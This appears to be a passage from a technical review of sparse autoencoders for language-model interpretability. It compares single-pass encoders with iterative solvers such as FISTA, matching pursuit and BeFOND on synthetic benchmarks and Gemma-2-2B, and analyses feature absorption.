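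The absolute scores are hard to interpret because about half of the true coefficients were negative. An encoder that cannot output negative numbers would score only 0.73 even if it got every positive coefficient right and returned zero for the rest. O'Neill and colleagues also used a simple solver, based on gradient steps rather than matching pursuit, and acknowledge that this may understate what inference-time optimisation can do. Least angle regression, a standard method for the Lasso, did much better than their own implementations when they used it to learn both the codes and the dictionary.

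Their formulas show how much computation the better codes take. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, encoding and decoding one activation takes about 0.8 million operations for a standard autoencoder and 2.9 million for a multilayer encoder with 1,024 hidden units. Each iteration of the separate optimisation takes another 0.8 million, so 100 iterations take about 100 times as much computation as the standard autoencoder. The separate optimisation needs no training when the dictionary is known, which helps if there are few activations to encode. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between trained encoders and separate optimisation that groups related features by angle.

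### Unseen combinations of features

These tests drew the training and test data from the same distribution, which suits an encoder that has learned which features usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead tested on combinations of features that never occurred in training. Feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the dictionary in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the held-out data. The training data also contains second-half features, but only in examples without feature 1. Active features have strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

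Their smallest case, with three features in two dimensions, shows why this is hard for a linear classifier. The three feature vectors point 120 degrees apart, and the first is twice as long as the others. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and only one linear classifier classifies all of it correctly. When features 1 and 3 occur together with strengths a and c, that classifier labels feature 1 as strong only if a is greater than 0.5 + 0.5c. Because feature 3 partly cancels feature 1, the classifier misses half of the cases in which feature 1 is strong, and its accuracy on this pair is 75 per cent.

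Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a more powerful encoder by adding a layer of 256 units to an autoencoder's encoder in a three-feature example. The larger encoder recovered the codes of pairs of features seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every example of the new pair to a support it had seen in training. The extra layer closed most of the amortisation gap on the training combinations, but the encoder did not learn a rule that worked for others.

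An oracle, FISTA run with the true dictionary, tested whether the problem was solvable at all. In tests with 50 to 200 features, the oracle's recovery score rose sharply to almost 1 once the number of dimensions passed about 2k·ln(n/k). The autoencoders' scores also rose with more dimensions, but levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

Larger tests had up to 10,000 features, with 10 active at a time. The same formula set the number of dimensions, which was 47 for 100 features and about 139 for 10,000. A classifier trained on the oracle's codes was correct about 97 per cent of the time on the held-out combinations at every size.

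The paper gives the oracle's recovery score as at least 0.95 in its results and at least 0.83 in its conclusion. Both can be correct, because the 0.95 appears with the results for familiar combinations, while the conclusion describes 0.83 as recovery on held-out ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues do not explain the drop. Part of it could come from how the score is averaged, because almost half of the features are never active in the held-out data. Their correlations are undefined, so the average depends on how the calculation treats them. Even 0.83 is far above what most of the autoencoders achieved.

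### A better solver on the same dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and ran 100 iterations of FISTA on them, starting from either zeros or the encoder's code. They also trained separate dictionaries by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. The table shows their approximate recovery scores.

| How the code was computed | Source of the dictionary | Recovery score |
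|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's encoder | Autoencoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA from zeros | Autoencoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA from the encoder's code | Autoencoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA | Learned with FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| FISTA | True dictionary | 0.95 or more |

The two starting points gave the same score, as expected with the Lasso. With only one to ten iterations, starting from the encoder's code helped a little for TopK and hardly at all for the other designs.

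The penalty λ may have put FISTA at a disadvantage, since the experiment used 0.1 while the autoencoders had trained with 0.0001. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried a range of penalties with 5,000 features, FISTA did best at about 0.5. At that penalty, it raised the score of ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders from roughly 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the oracle's 0.95.

The encoders' supports were almost entirely wrong at this size. Of the ten features present, the ReLU encoder found about one while activating 120. JumpReLU activated 300 and found one or two. TopK activated the right number, but on average only 0.3 of its ten were correct. Refitting the coefficients by least squares on the encoders' supports made recovery worse, as one would expect if the selected features are wrong.

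A better solver could do little here because the dictionaries were wrong too. The average cosine similarity between a learned vector and its true counterpart was only 0.2 to 0.35. Among 5,000 random vectors in about 125 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.33. The learned dictionaries were therefore hardly closer to the truth than random ones. The learned vectors had nearly the right lengths, and correcting the lengths did not change the score.

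TopK with 100 features was the exception. Its dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true one, and FISTA on this dictionary scored about 0.87 on held-out combinations. TopK's own encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations at that size, and about half of the features it activated were wrong. Replacing the encoder therefore roughly doubled the score in the one case where the autoencoder's dictionary was nearly right. This is some of the best evidence that the encoder matters too, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention it only as an exception.

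The paper is inconsistent about whether larger TopK dictionaries were also good. According to the main text, the advantage disappears at scale, but an appendix figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, poor dictionary directions cannot explain why TopK failed with 5,000 features.

### Learning the dictionary with FISTA

With 100 features, the recovery score of the dictionaries learned with FISTA rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders barely improved even with 100,000, and the JumpReLU autoencoder's score fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On the held-out combinations, a classifier using the codes from FISTA was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a linear probe on the raw activations. Classifiers using the autoencoders' codes did worse than the probe.

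FISTA also learned poor dictionaries when there were many more features. Its recovery score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, although it did about equally badly on familiar and held-out combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem.

But their experiments do not separate the number of features from the amount of data per feature. All the larger tests used 5,000 training activations. With 10 features active at a time, each feature appeared in only about ten activations when there were 5,000 features, and about five when there were 10,000. In the test with 100 features and 100 activations, each feature appeared about ten times, and the score had already fallen to 0.5. A shortage of examples could therefore explain much of the failure. By comparison, O'Neill and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,896 features for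 GPT-2 on 406 million tokens, or about 24,000 per feature.

The largest tests also pack the features much more tightly than usual, with about 72 per dimension, compared with about seven for an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B. In one set of measurements, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90 per cent of their features, far too many for interpreting a model. These results show that an autoencoder can learn a bad dictionary, but they are a poor guide to the quality of the dictionaries that well-trained autoencoders learn.

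An autoencoder's dictionary can still be a useful starting point for FISTA. With 100 features, starting from the TopK dictionary raised the held-out score from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates. Starting from a random dictionary, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach a similar level. Starting from the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved 20 to 50 rounds. With 5,000 features or more, starting from an autoencoder's dictionary gave no advantage. Learning a dictionary of up to 1,000 features with FISTA took about as long as training an autoencoder, but larger dictionaries took as much as 6,000 seconds.

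### Probing language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared codes for language models using sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can predict a label, such as the topic of a text, from the codes. For Pythia-70M, they used eight text classification datasets and dictionaries of 2,048 vectors trained on only 50,000 tokens. They also applied the test to Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 vectors.

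Such a test can compare how useful different codes are, but it is a weak test of whether they contain the true features. In the synthetic experiments with 10,000 features, a linear readout learned to predict one label without recovering most of the features. It ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 93 per cent of the time, but its recovery score was only 0.07.

Probing results also depend on which methods the codes are compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In the synthetic tests, the autoencoders' codes likewise had no consistent advantage over raw activations, although codes from FISTA did when the dictionary was good. With up to 500 features, the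 FISTA codes reached 92 per cent accuracy on held-out combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. A bad dictionary or a bad encoder could therefore cause poor probing results even if sparse codes are useful.

### Encoder or dictionary

In an abstract published in conference proceedings in August 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder, describing the amortisation gap as larger than all other sources of error. They report that solving for each code separately helps substantially, even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In a revised version of the paper, they instead identify the dictionary as the limiting factor and report that replacing the encoder doesn't close the gap. The summary on their code page, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (2026), also attributes the autoencoders' failure to dictionary vectors that point in the wrong directions.

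The revised version still contains some support for the earlier view. According to an appendix, FISTA on frozen dictionaries consistently improved on the encoders, most clearly for held-out combinations. Given this result and the gains from a better penalty and from the TopK dictionary, saying that the encoder doesn't matter would be too strong. But the dictionary set the upper limit on recovery in these experiments. FISTA recovered nearly everything with the true dictionary but less than half with most of the learned ones.

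A solver can reduce the error without recovering any more features. Suppose the true features are d1 = (1, 0, 0) and d2 = (0, 1, 0), but the autoencoder has learned only their mixture, m = (0.707, 0.707, 0). If the activation is d1 and the encoder returns m with a coefficient of 1, the squared error is 0.586. The best coefficient, 0.707, lowers the error to 0.5. But 0.707 is also the best coefficient for d2, so no solver using this dictionary can distinguish the two features.

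When the dictionary is only slightly wrong, its errors act like noise in the activation, and a good solver can still find most of the true features. If a learned vector has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true one, it can account for 0.93², or 86 per cent, of the feature's squared length. With a similarity of 0.3 it can account for only 9 per cent, and the solver must fit the rest with other vectors, which will mostly be wrong. This is why FISTA worked well on the TopK dictionary with 100 features and poorly on the dictionaries with 5,000.

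The same distinction reconciles the other experiments. A good solver usually reconstructs activations better than an encoder does, whatever the dictionary. Smith's gains in loss recovered are consistent with this, and could occur even if the dictionary did not contain the model's true features. O'Neill and colleagues measured recovery instead, and found that the solver improved it with the true dictionary but not with the one the autoencoder had learned.

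For a language model, nobody knows how close the learned directions are to the true ones. So if a solver reconstructs Gemma-2-2B's activations better than the encoder does, it may be recovering more of the model's features, as it did with TopK, or it may only be using the wrong features to fit them.

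## Training dictionaries with iterative inference

When a solver computes the codes during training, instead of being added afterward to a fixed dictionary, it influences which dictionary is learned. Several groups have built systems that work this way, and their results on language models range from worse than a standard autoencoder to clearly better.

### How the codes shape the dictionary

Mencattini and colleagues point out that training can use only the codes that the encoder can produce. These codes affect the dictionary through the gradient. With the code for an activation fixed, one gradient step on the squared error moves each dictionary vector dᵢ in the direction of the residual r by an amount proportional to zᵢ, so vectors outside the support do not move.

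In the four-vector example, with x = d1 + d2, the choice of solver therefore decides which vectors change.

| Code used in training | Residual | Vectors that move |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code, d1 + d2 | 0 | None |
| Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit, 0.4375·d1 + 0.9375·d3 | (0, 0.4375, −0.496) | d1 and d3 |
| Tied TopK encoder, d1 + 1.2·d3 | (−0.72, 0.28, −0.635) | d1 and d3 |

The exact code leaves a correct dictionary unchanged, but the code from orthogonal matching pursuit makes it worse. If we add 0.2·zᵢr to each vector and rescale to length 1, the inner product of d3 with x rises from 1.2 to 1.27, so the algorithm will select d3 by a wider margin next time. d1 picks up a small component of d2, while d2 stays the same even though it is present in the activation. A solver's mistake can thus reinforce itself. Other activations, such as d3 alone, pull d3 back toward its original direction,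 so the outcome depends on how often each combination occurs.

Solvers also differ in how well they handle overlap between feature vectors. A single-pass encoder makes errors when two overlapping features are active together, and training can reduce those errors by pushing their vectors apart. Costa and colleagues found that single-pass autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits tended to learn dictionaries of nearly perpendicular vectors. A solver that corrects for overlap weakens this pressure, which helps if the true features overlap.

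*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, by Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), depends most directly on the solver. It builds the dictionary from the activations themselves, without gradient descent. It encodes each activation in a set using matching pursuit on the dictionary so far, and adds the activation, rescaled to length 1, whenever the squared error exceeds a threshold. The threshold controls how large the dictionary grows. This takes about 1 per cent of the time and data needed to train a sparse autoencoder, and Leask et al. could run it on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with one consumer graphics card. Each dictionary vector is also labelled with the prompt and token that produced it.

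When Leask and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the language models, predictions worsened about as much as with autoencoders or slightly more on Pythia models, and substantially more on Gemma 2. Each dictionary vector is a whole activation, so it contains every feature that was active on its token, possibly dozens. Automated interpretability scores were nevertheless comparable to those of autoencoders.

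### Matching pursuit autoencoders

Costa and colleagues train the dictionary by gradient descent but replace the encoder with matching pursuit. The same dictionary selects features and reconstructs the activation, so the model has about half the parameters of a standard autoencoder. In a companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical*, they argue that matching pursuit suits concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Earlier work suggests that language models represent a general concept and its special cases in perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", may overlap. They call this arrangement conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit fits it because each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the vector just chosen.

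They tested the idea on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents and nine were children, with three children under each of three parents. A child could be active only together with its parent, and siblings never occurred together, so an input contained at most two concepts, and 1.36 on average. They compared matching pursuit with ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders and with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains each nested part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself so that general features come first.

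With no overlap between siblings, the ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The learned vector for a child contained some of its parent's direction, and the parent's coefficient was too low whenever the child was active. The Matryoshka autoencoder sometimes avoided this, but its learned sibling vectors had negative inner products that the true vectors did not have. Matching pursuit recovered the dictionary and the codes perfectly, both in this setting and when siblings had a correlation of 0.3. It recovered the structure only partly at 0.6, and all the methods did badly at 0.9.

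The true vectors were perpendicular in the test without overlap, so the single-pass encoder's inability to correct for overlap cannot explain the result. Some of matching pursuit's advantage may come from having no target for the number of active features. The other autoencoders were trained towards an average of 1.36, which rewards them for representing a parent and child with one vector. Matching pursuit kept adding features until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the support stopped changing.

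The evidence from real models is mostly about reconstruction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, on four vision models, a matching pursuit autoencoder explained more variance than the other autoencoders at similar sparsity. The matching pursuit autoencoder's error also kept falling when it could use more features after training, whereas a TopK autoencoder's error could rise beyond the k it was trained with. On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the vectors chosen in early steps looked like whole digits, and those chosen later looked like pen strokes that refined them.

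The learned dictionaries had higher cumulative coherence than those of standard autoencoders, but the features that matching pursuit selected together overlapped less. Like gradient pursuit, matching pursuit tends to avoid vectors close to those already chosen, even if two similar features are both present.

Another test used joint representations of images and captions from models such as CLIP. Standard autoencoders learned many features that responded only to images or only to text, while autoencoders using matching pursuit learned more that responded to both. The only language-model experiment, a preliminary one on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, reproduced the findings on reconstruction and coherence. The paper presents matching pursuit as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a superior architecture, and warns that a greedy algorithm may be brittle.

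### Matching pursuit on Gemma-2-2B

In December 2025, David Chanin trained matching pursuit autoencoders on a larger language model, with less encouraging results. Each dictionary had about 32,000 vectors and was trained on 300 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One autoencoder averaged about 85 active features and another about 265. For comparison, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with the same data, dictionary size and sparsity.

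Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better in every case, but it did worse at sparse probing across more than 140 datasets, both with one feature per classifier and with 16.

Absorption was worse too, although the tree experiment had suggested that matching pursuit would prevent it. If the vector for "golden retriever" absorbs part of the "dog" direction, the "dog" feature may stay off when the text mentions a golden retriever, making it an unreliable detector of dogs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces the problem to hierarchical features and reports it in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. On the absorption test in SAEBench, a standard suite for evaluating autoencoders, matching pursuit scored much worse than BatchTopK, and Matryoshka scored best. According to Chanin, absorption is one way to reconstruct activations with fewer features,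 and a more flexible encoder can do this more effectively.

The sequential steps made training slow. Without a step limit, a run could take more than 100 hours on one Nvidia H100, compared with about two for a standard autoencoder. Limits of 300 and 400 steps cut this to roughly 24 hours. A version that always took 85 steps trained more than three times faster than these limited runs and reconstructed slightly better. A clear advantage was that every dictionary vector remained in use.

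These were a few runs on one layer, and Chanin did not present them as a rigorous study. They are still stronger evidence about language models than the tree experiment, because they tested the features on real activations and controlled for sparsity.

### Fitting the overlap between features

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so the Gemma runs could not show why reconstruction improved while the features got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a synthetic benchmark with known features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Most of them belong to trees of related features, and feature frequencies range from 40 per cent of inputs down to 0.05 per cent. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

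Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 dictionary vectors because they assumed that language models have more features than any autoencoder can hold. They trained each type with five random seeds at average L0 values from 15 to 45. They scored the dictionary by its similarity to the true directions and the codes by F1, which is high only if a feature is active on most of the right inputs and few of the wrong ones.

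Matching pursuit again reconstructed best but scored poorly on both measures of feature quality. Matryoshka had the best features, reaching an F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Logistic-regression probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so a linear readout could recover most of the information. The ordering held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees.

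The most informative experiment reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap increased, reconstruction got worse for the other autoencoders but improved for matching pursuit, even though its dictionary and codes became less accurate. Matching pursuit was evidently using accidental overlaps to fit parts of the activation unrelated to the chosen features.

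Fewer dimensions make this easier, as a rough calculation shows. If the residual points in a random direction and the dictionary consists of 4,096 random vectors, the best match removes about 0.9 per cent of the residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5 per cent in 256. The autoencoders in this experiment used about 25 features per input, so these small gains can add up. A single-pass encoder is probably less prone to the problem because it ranks features by their inner products with the whole activation, where strong features dominate. Later steps of matching pursuit rank them by their inner products with the residual, which may be mostly interference.

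Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may explain why the simple encoder is hard to beat in practice despite its theoretical limits. Their benchmark's features are linear by construction, so it is an easier test than a language model in at least one respect.

### Deeper and partly amortised encoders

Inference can be improved without running a solver for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of model on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 features. The first used the standard ReLU encoder, the second used an encoder with a hidden layer, and the third computed codes with a locally competitive algorithm, an iterative form of sparse coding in which active features inhibit others that overlap with them.

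Interpretability was scored on 500 random features from each model. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature from the ten tokens that activated it most and from the feature's effect on the model's predictions. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average L0 | Features never active | Median F1 of explanations |
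|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass, ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| One hidden layer of 8,448 units | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The deeper encoder had the lowest error and by far the highest interpretability score. This counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder must find features that are harder to interpret. However, O'Neill and colleagues say that the size of the deeper encoder's advantage still needs explaining, and that testing only the strongest activations could miss how a feature behaves when it is weakly active. An encoder could also score highly by computing some concepts itself from information in the activation, even if the language model doesn't use them as features.

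The result for iterative coding is weak evidence against it. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its score to training they had not optimised for this scale. None of its coefficients was exactly zero, so they counted a feature as active only if its coefficient was above 0.00001. By that count, it had about half as many active features as the other two methods. Its higher error may therefore be due as much to greater sparsity as to worse inference.

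Sun, Wang and Hu are more optimistic about reducing amortisation. They studied four faults: absorption, the splitting of general features into specific ones, features that never fire, and features that fire on too many inputs. Greater sparsity typically made several of these worse, and they blame amortised inference. The faults became significantly less severe when they used semi-amortised inference, which combines an encoder with some optimisation for each input, or dropped amortisation altogether.

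Their own compromise, LocA-SAE, groups related features by angle, which should allow some local adjustment with less computation than separate optimisation. Their finding on absorption is the opposite of Chanin's, so absorption must depend on more than the amount of amortisation. Results on unfamiliar combinations of features also favour partial amortisation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that hybrid methods recovered more performance the further they moved from a fixed encoder.

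### BeFOND

The strongest results so far for iterative inference on a language model come from BeFOND, a system by Vafaii and colleagues. It has no encoder and changes both how codes are computed and how the dictionary learns from them.

BeFOND treats every feature as either present with strength 1 or absent, so the length of a dictionary vector represents how strong the feature is. For each activation, it stores a probability rᵢ that feature i is present. Inference adjusts all the probabilities together to balance reconstruction error against departure from the features' usual frequencies. If the noise has variance s² in every coordinate and the two parts have their standard weights, inference settles where the log-odds of each feature are

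uᵢ = aᵢ + (⟨dᵢ, x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼdⱼ⟩ − ½‖dᵢ‖²)/s²

Here aᵢ is the log-odds of the feature before the activation is known, and the sum runs over all other features. Subtracting their contributions rⱼdⱼ is a probabilistic version of explaining away.

The four-vector example shows the benefit of updating all the probabilities together. Let each feature have a prior probability of 0.1 and let s² be 0.1. For x = d1 + d2, the probability of d3 rises fastest at first because d3 has the largest inner product with x. But the probabilities of d1 and d2 also rise, and together these two features soon account for the evidence in favour of d3. At convergence, the probabilities are 0.94 for d1 and d2 and less than 0.01 for d3. Matching pursuit, in contrast, commits to d3 in its first step. But BeFOND can also get stuck. If inference started with the probability of d3 near 1, it would stay there, and d1 and d2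 would remain off.

The other change speeds up the learning of rare features. Ordinary gradient descent improves a rare feature's vector slowly, because the vector moves only when the feature is active. Vafaii and colleagues use natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. For a feature that does not interact with others, this means dividing the vector's update by the feature's expected frequency, so rare and common features are learned at the same rate.

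They prove this exactly for fixed codes, provided that the expected and inferred frequencies of features and pairs of features agree. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/√i and there are 16,384 features, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 128 times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Under similar simplifying assumptions, Adam, the optimiser that most autoencoders are trained with, reduces this lower bound to about 11.

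On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND learned dictionaries closer to the true one than any baseline did at every level of overlap, and their accuracy fell only modestly as overlap increased. When the dictionary had room for all 16,384 features, BeFOND was also best at detecting the rarest quarter of them. Removing the interactions between features made the dictionary worse, especially when overlap was high. Restoring only the interactions that suppress features recovered much of the loss, while keeping only those that excite features activated nearly every feature in the dictionary. These results are good evidence that explaining away itself contributed to the improvement.

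The tests on Gemma-2-2B used layer 12 again, with up to 524,288 dictionary vectors. One was sparse probing with a single feature, on 113 tasks. The other, RAVEL, tries to change one attribute of something the model represents and checks whether only that attribute changes. The table gives the results for the largest dictionaries. Gemma Scope is Google's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2.

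| Method | Training tokens | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Single-pass autoencoders on the same data | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative mean-field inference with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND's lead on RAVEL came in roughly equal parts from changing the intended attribute more often and disturbing the others less. Its RAVEL score rose from 0.786 to 0.827 as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 vectors, while the single-pass autoencoders largely stopped improving. Its lead in probing was much smaller, and the methods were closer still with five features per classifier. On other measures of probing performance, their ranking changed with dictionary size.

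Gemma Scope used 160 times as many tokens as BeFOND, but this does not mean that BeFOND needs only 1/160 of the computation. In the evaluation, BeFOND ran ten inference steps for each activation. If each step multiplies once by the dictionary and once by its transpose, encoding an activation takes as much computation as about 20 encoder passes, or 24 billion multiplications at the largest size. Vafaii and colleagues list the computation needed for inference and dictionary updates as a limitation. Gemma Scope also kept its own preprocessing, while the other models received rescaled activations, so the fairest comparison is with the autoencoders that Vafaii and colleagues trained themselves.

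### Why the results differ

The last row of the table shows that iterative inference does not guarantee a better dictionary. The mean-field baseline also refines a set of probabilities for each activation, with 20 steps at evaluation instead of ten, yet it did worse than BatchTopK on RAVEL. Its dictionary was trained with Adam, which suggests that the learning rule is important to BeFOND's success. Tests on synthetic data support this. Versions of BeFOND with ordinary gradients needed more dictionary updates and still recovered the features less well, even after separate tuning.

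How a solver decides that a feature is present probably matters too. Matching pursuit with a fixed number of steps adds another feature even if only interference is left, and stopping only when the residual is small also tends to make it fit interference. BeFOND's prior requires evidence for each feature, and more evidence for rarer ones. If a feature is present on one input in a thousand, the evidence has to raise its odds by a factor of 999 before it is more likely to be present than absent. Accidental overlaps are therefore less likely to activate a feature, but the solver may also miss rare features that are only weakly present.

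A further problem with greedy selection is that nonnegative matching pursuit cannot reduce a coefficient it has set too high. Methods that update all coefficients together, such as FISTA, can correct an early mistake. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA learned good dictionaries when each feature had enough examples. But O'Neill and colleagues tried iterative coding with joint updates on GPT-2, and its features were no more interpretable than those of the standard encoder. Joint updates therefore seem to help only if the sparsity settings and the dictionary training are also good.

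Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The favourable results for matching pursuit on large models are for reconstruction and the arrangement of features, while the unfavourable ones are for probing and absorption. BeFOND's results on Gemma are for probing and RAVEL, neither of which measures absorption directly. Vafaii and colleagues did not include matching pursuit among their baselines, so it is still uncertain how much the solver, the prior and the learning rule each matter on a language model. Training matching pursuit dictionaries with BeFOND's learning rule, at the same L0 and on the same activations, would help to separate their effects.

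## Whether a better optimum gives a better interpretation

The argument for closing the amortisation gap has four steps:

1. A model's features are sparse, so only a few are active on any token.
2. The dictionary contains those features.
3. The sparsest code that reconstructs an activation accurately is therefore the true one.
4. A better solver comes closer to that code, so it gives a truer reading of the model.

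### Sparse features and complete dictionaries

Sparsity is a plausible assumption about language models, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) base the assumption on an old hypothesis that many variables in nature are sparse, and on the few language-model features that researchers understood at the time. They also leave open whether models are composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

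Some variables are not sparse. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, discusses autoencoder features for Gemma 2 that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs and come in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell solves a simple case exactly, with a single variable, nonnegative coefficients and a very small penalty on their sum. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the best dictionary gives it one vector. Otherwise the best dictionary gives it two opposite vectors, so one variable looks like two features even when every code is optimal. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, in *Projecting Assumptions*, found more generally that each type of autoencoder assumes concepts have a certain structure and fails to recover concepts that lack it.

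The dictionary is also unlikely to be complete. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 dictionary vectors for one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of their features. If every dictionary contained all the model's features, those features would be among the shared 30 per cent, and the other 70 per cent of each dictionary would be something else. If each dictionary were a random sample of a larger set, a 30 per cent overlap would mean that each was missing about 70 per cent of that set. In both cases, a solver will often have to represent an activation with vectors that do not correspond to the features in it.

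### Absorption as an optimum

Even with sparse features and a complete dictionary, the sparsest code can be the wrong one. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent p represents a general feature, such as a word starting with S. The child c represents a specific feature that occurs only when the parent does, such as the word "short". The dictionary contains p, c and a third vector m = (p + c)/√2. When both features are present, two codes reproduce the activation exactly.

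| Code | Active features | Sum of coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.414·m | 1 | 1.414 | 0 |

A solver that minimises the number of nonzeros returns m, and so does basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the coefficients. Someone who reads the support will conclude that p is absent, although "short" does start with S. This is feature absorption, and it occurs here even though the solver has found the optimum. With a fixed limit of k = 2, the two codes tie, but if a third, unrelated feature is also present, only the code with m can include it within the limit.

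A cruder method can give a better interpretation of this example. A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 computes 1.414 for m and 1 for both p and c, so it keeps m and one of the other two. If it keeps p, it correctly shows the parent as active, but the reconstruction has a squared error of 1.

None of this contradicts the uniqueness theorem. The three vectors are linearly dependent, so the theorem covers only codes with one active feature. One might blame the dictionary for containing m at all, but training tends to create such vectors. Suppose the dictionary starts with only p and c, and training tilts c slightly towards p, giving c′ = (c + εp)/√(1 + ε²). Then

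p + c = (1 − ε)·p + √(1 + ε²)·c′

The reconstruction is still exact, but the sum of the coefficients has fallen from 2 to about 2 − ε. Because c never occurs alone, the tilt makes no input harder to reconstruct. The sum keeps falling until ε reaches 1, at which point c′ equals m and p is no longer active.

Dorrell proves a general version for dictionaries trained with a penalty on the sum of nonnegative coefficients. If one feature (the child) is active only when another (the parent) is, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unless they point in the same direction. The optimum can avoid such pairs by splitting the parent into one feature for each child. It can also keep a parent feature that is active only when none of the children is, which is called absorption.

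An incorrect dictionary can still score better than the correct one when the hierarchy has a few exceptions. If c occurs alone, a dictionary with only p and m leaves a squared error of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1 per active feature, replacing c with m still lowers the average total of error and penalty if fewer than one in six occurrences of c are without p.

Dorrell tested whether an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small met the condition that optimal features must satisfy. No pair among 3,700 features violated it on text like the training data, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a rare feature for French loan words in English became active across French text, including whenever a certain grammatical feature was active. A dictionary that is close to optimal for one kind of text can therefore be poor for another, and a solver cannot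 fix that either.

A larger dictionary makes the problem worse. A single vector pointing in the direction of an activation can always replace two vectors that together explain it, which reduces the sum of the coefficients. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary, if it is large enough, can have one vector for every activation in the data.

The objective can also remove the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider children that each consist of a shared direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. If k children are active and each active feature costs λ, representing every child costs kλ. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus a squared error of kα², which is cheaper when

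λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the loss is 1.2 using the children and 1.1 using the shared direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call this absorption too, although the parent replaces the children instead of the reverse. In synthetic data, an exact comparison of losses matched their formula to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings.

Amortised inference, which Sun, Wang and Hu argue causes absorption, cannot be the only cause, because the exact code for p + c also shows absorption. A single-pass encoder can learn absorption perfectly. If its row for p is p − c and its row for m is √2·c, it returns p when p is alone and 1.414·m when p and c are both present. An imperfect encoder may still add errors of its own, which would explain why Sun, Wang and Hu saw improvement when they relied less on the encoder.

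Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the amortisation gap is largest when features are correlated or hierarchical. If so, a solver changes the codes most in the cases where the objective is least reliable.

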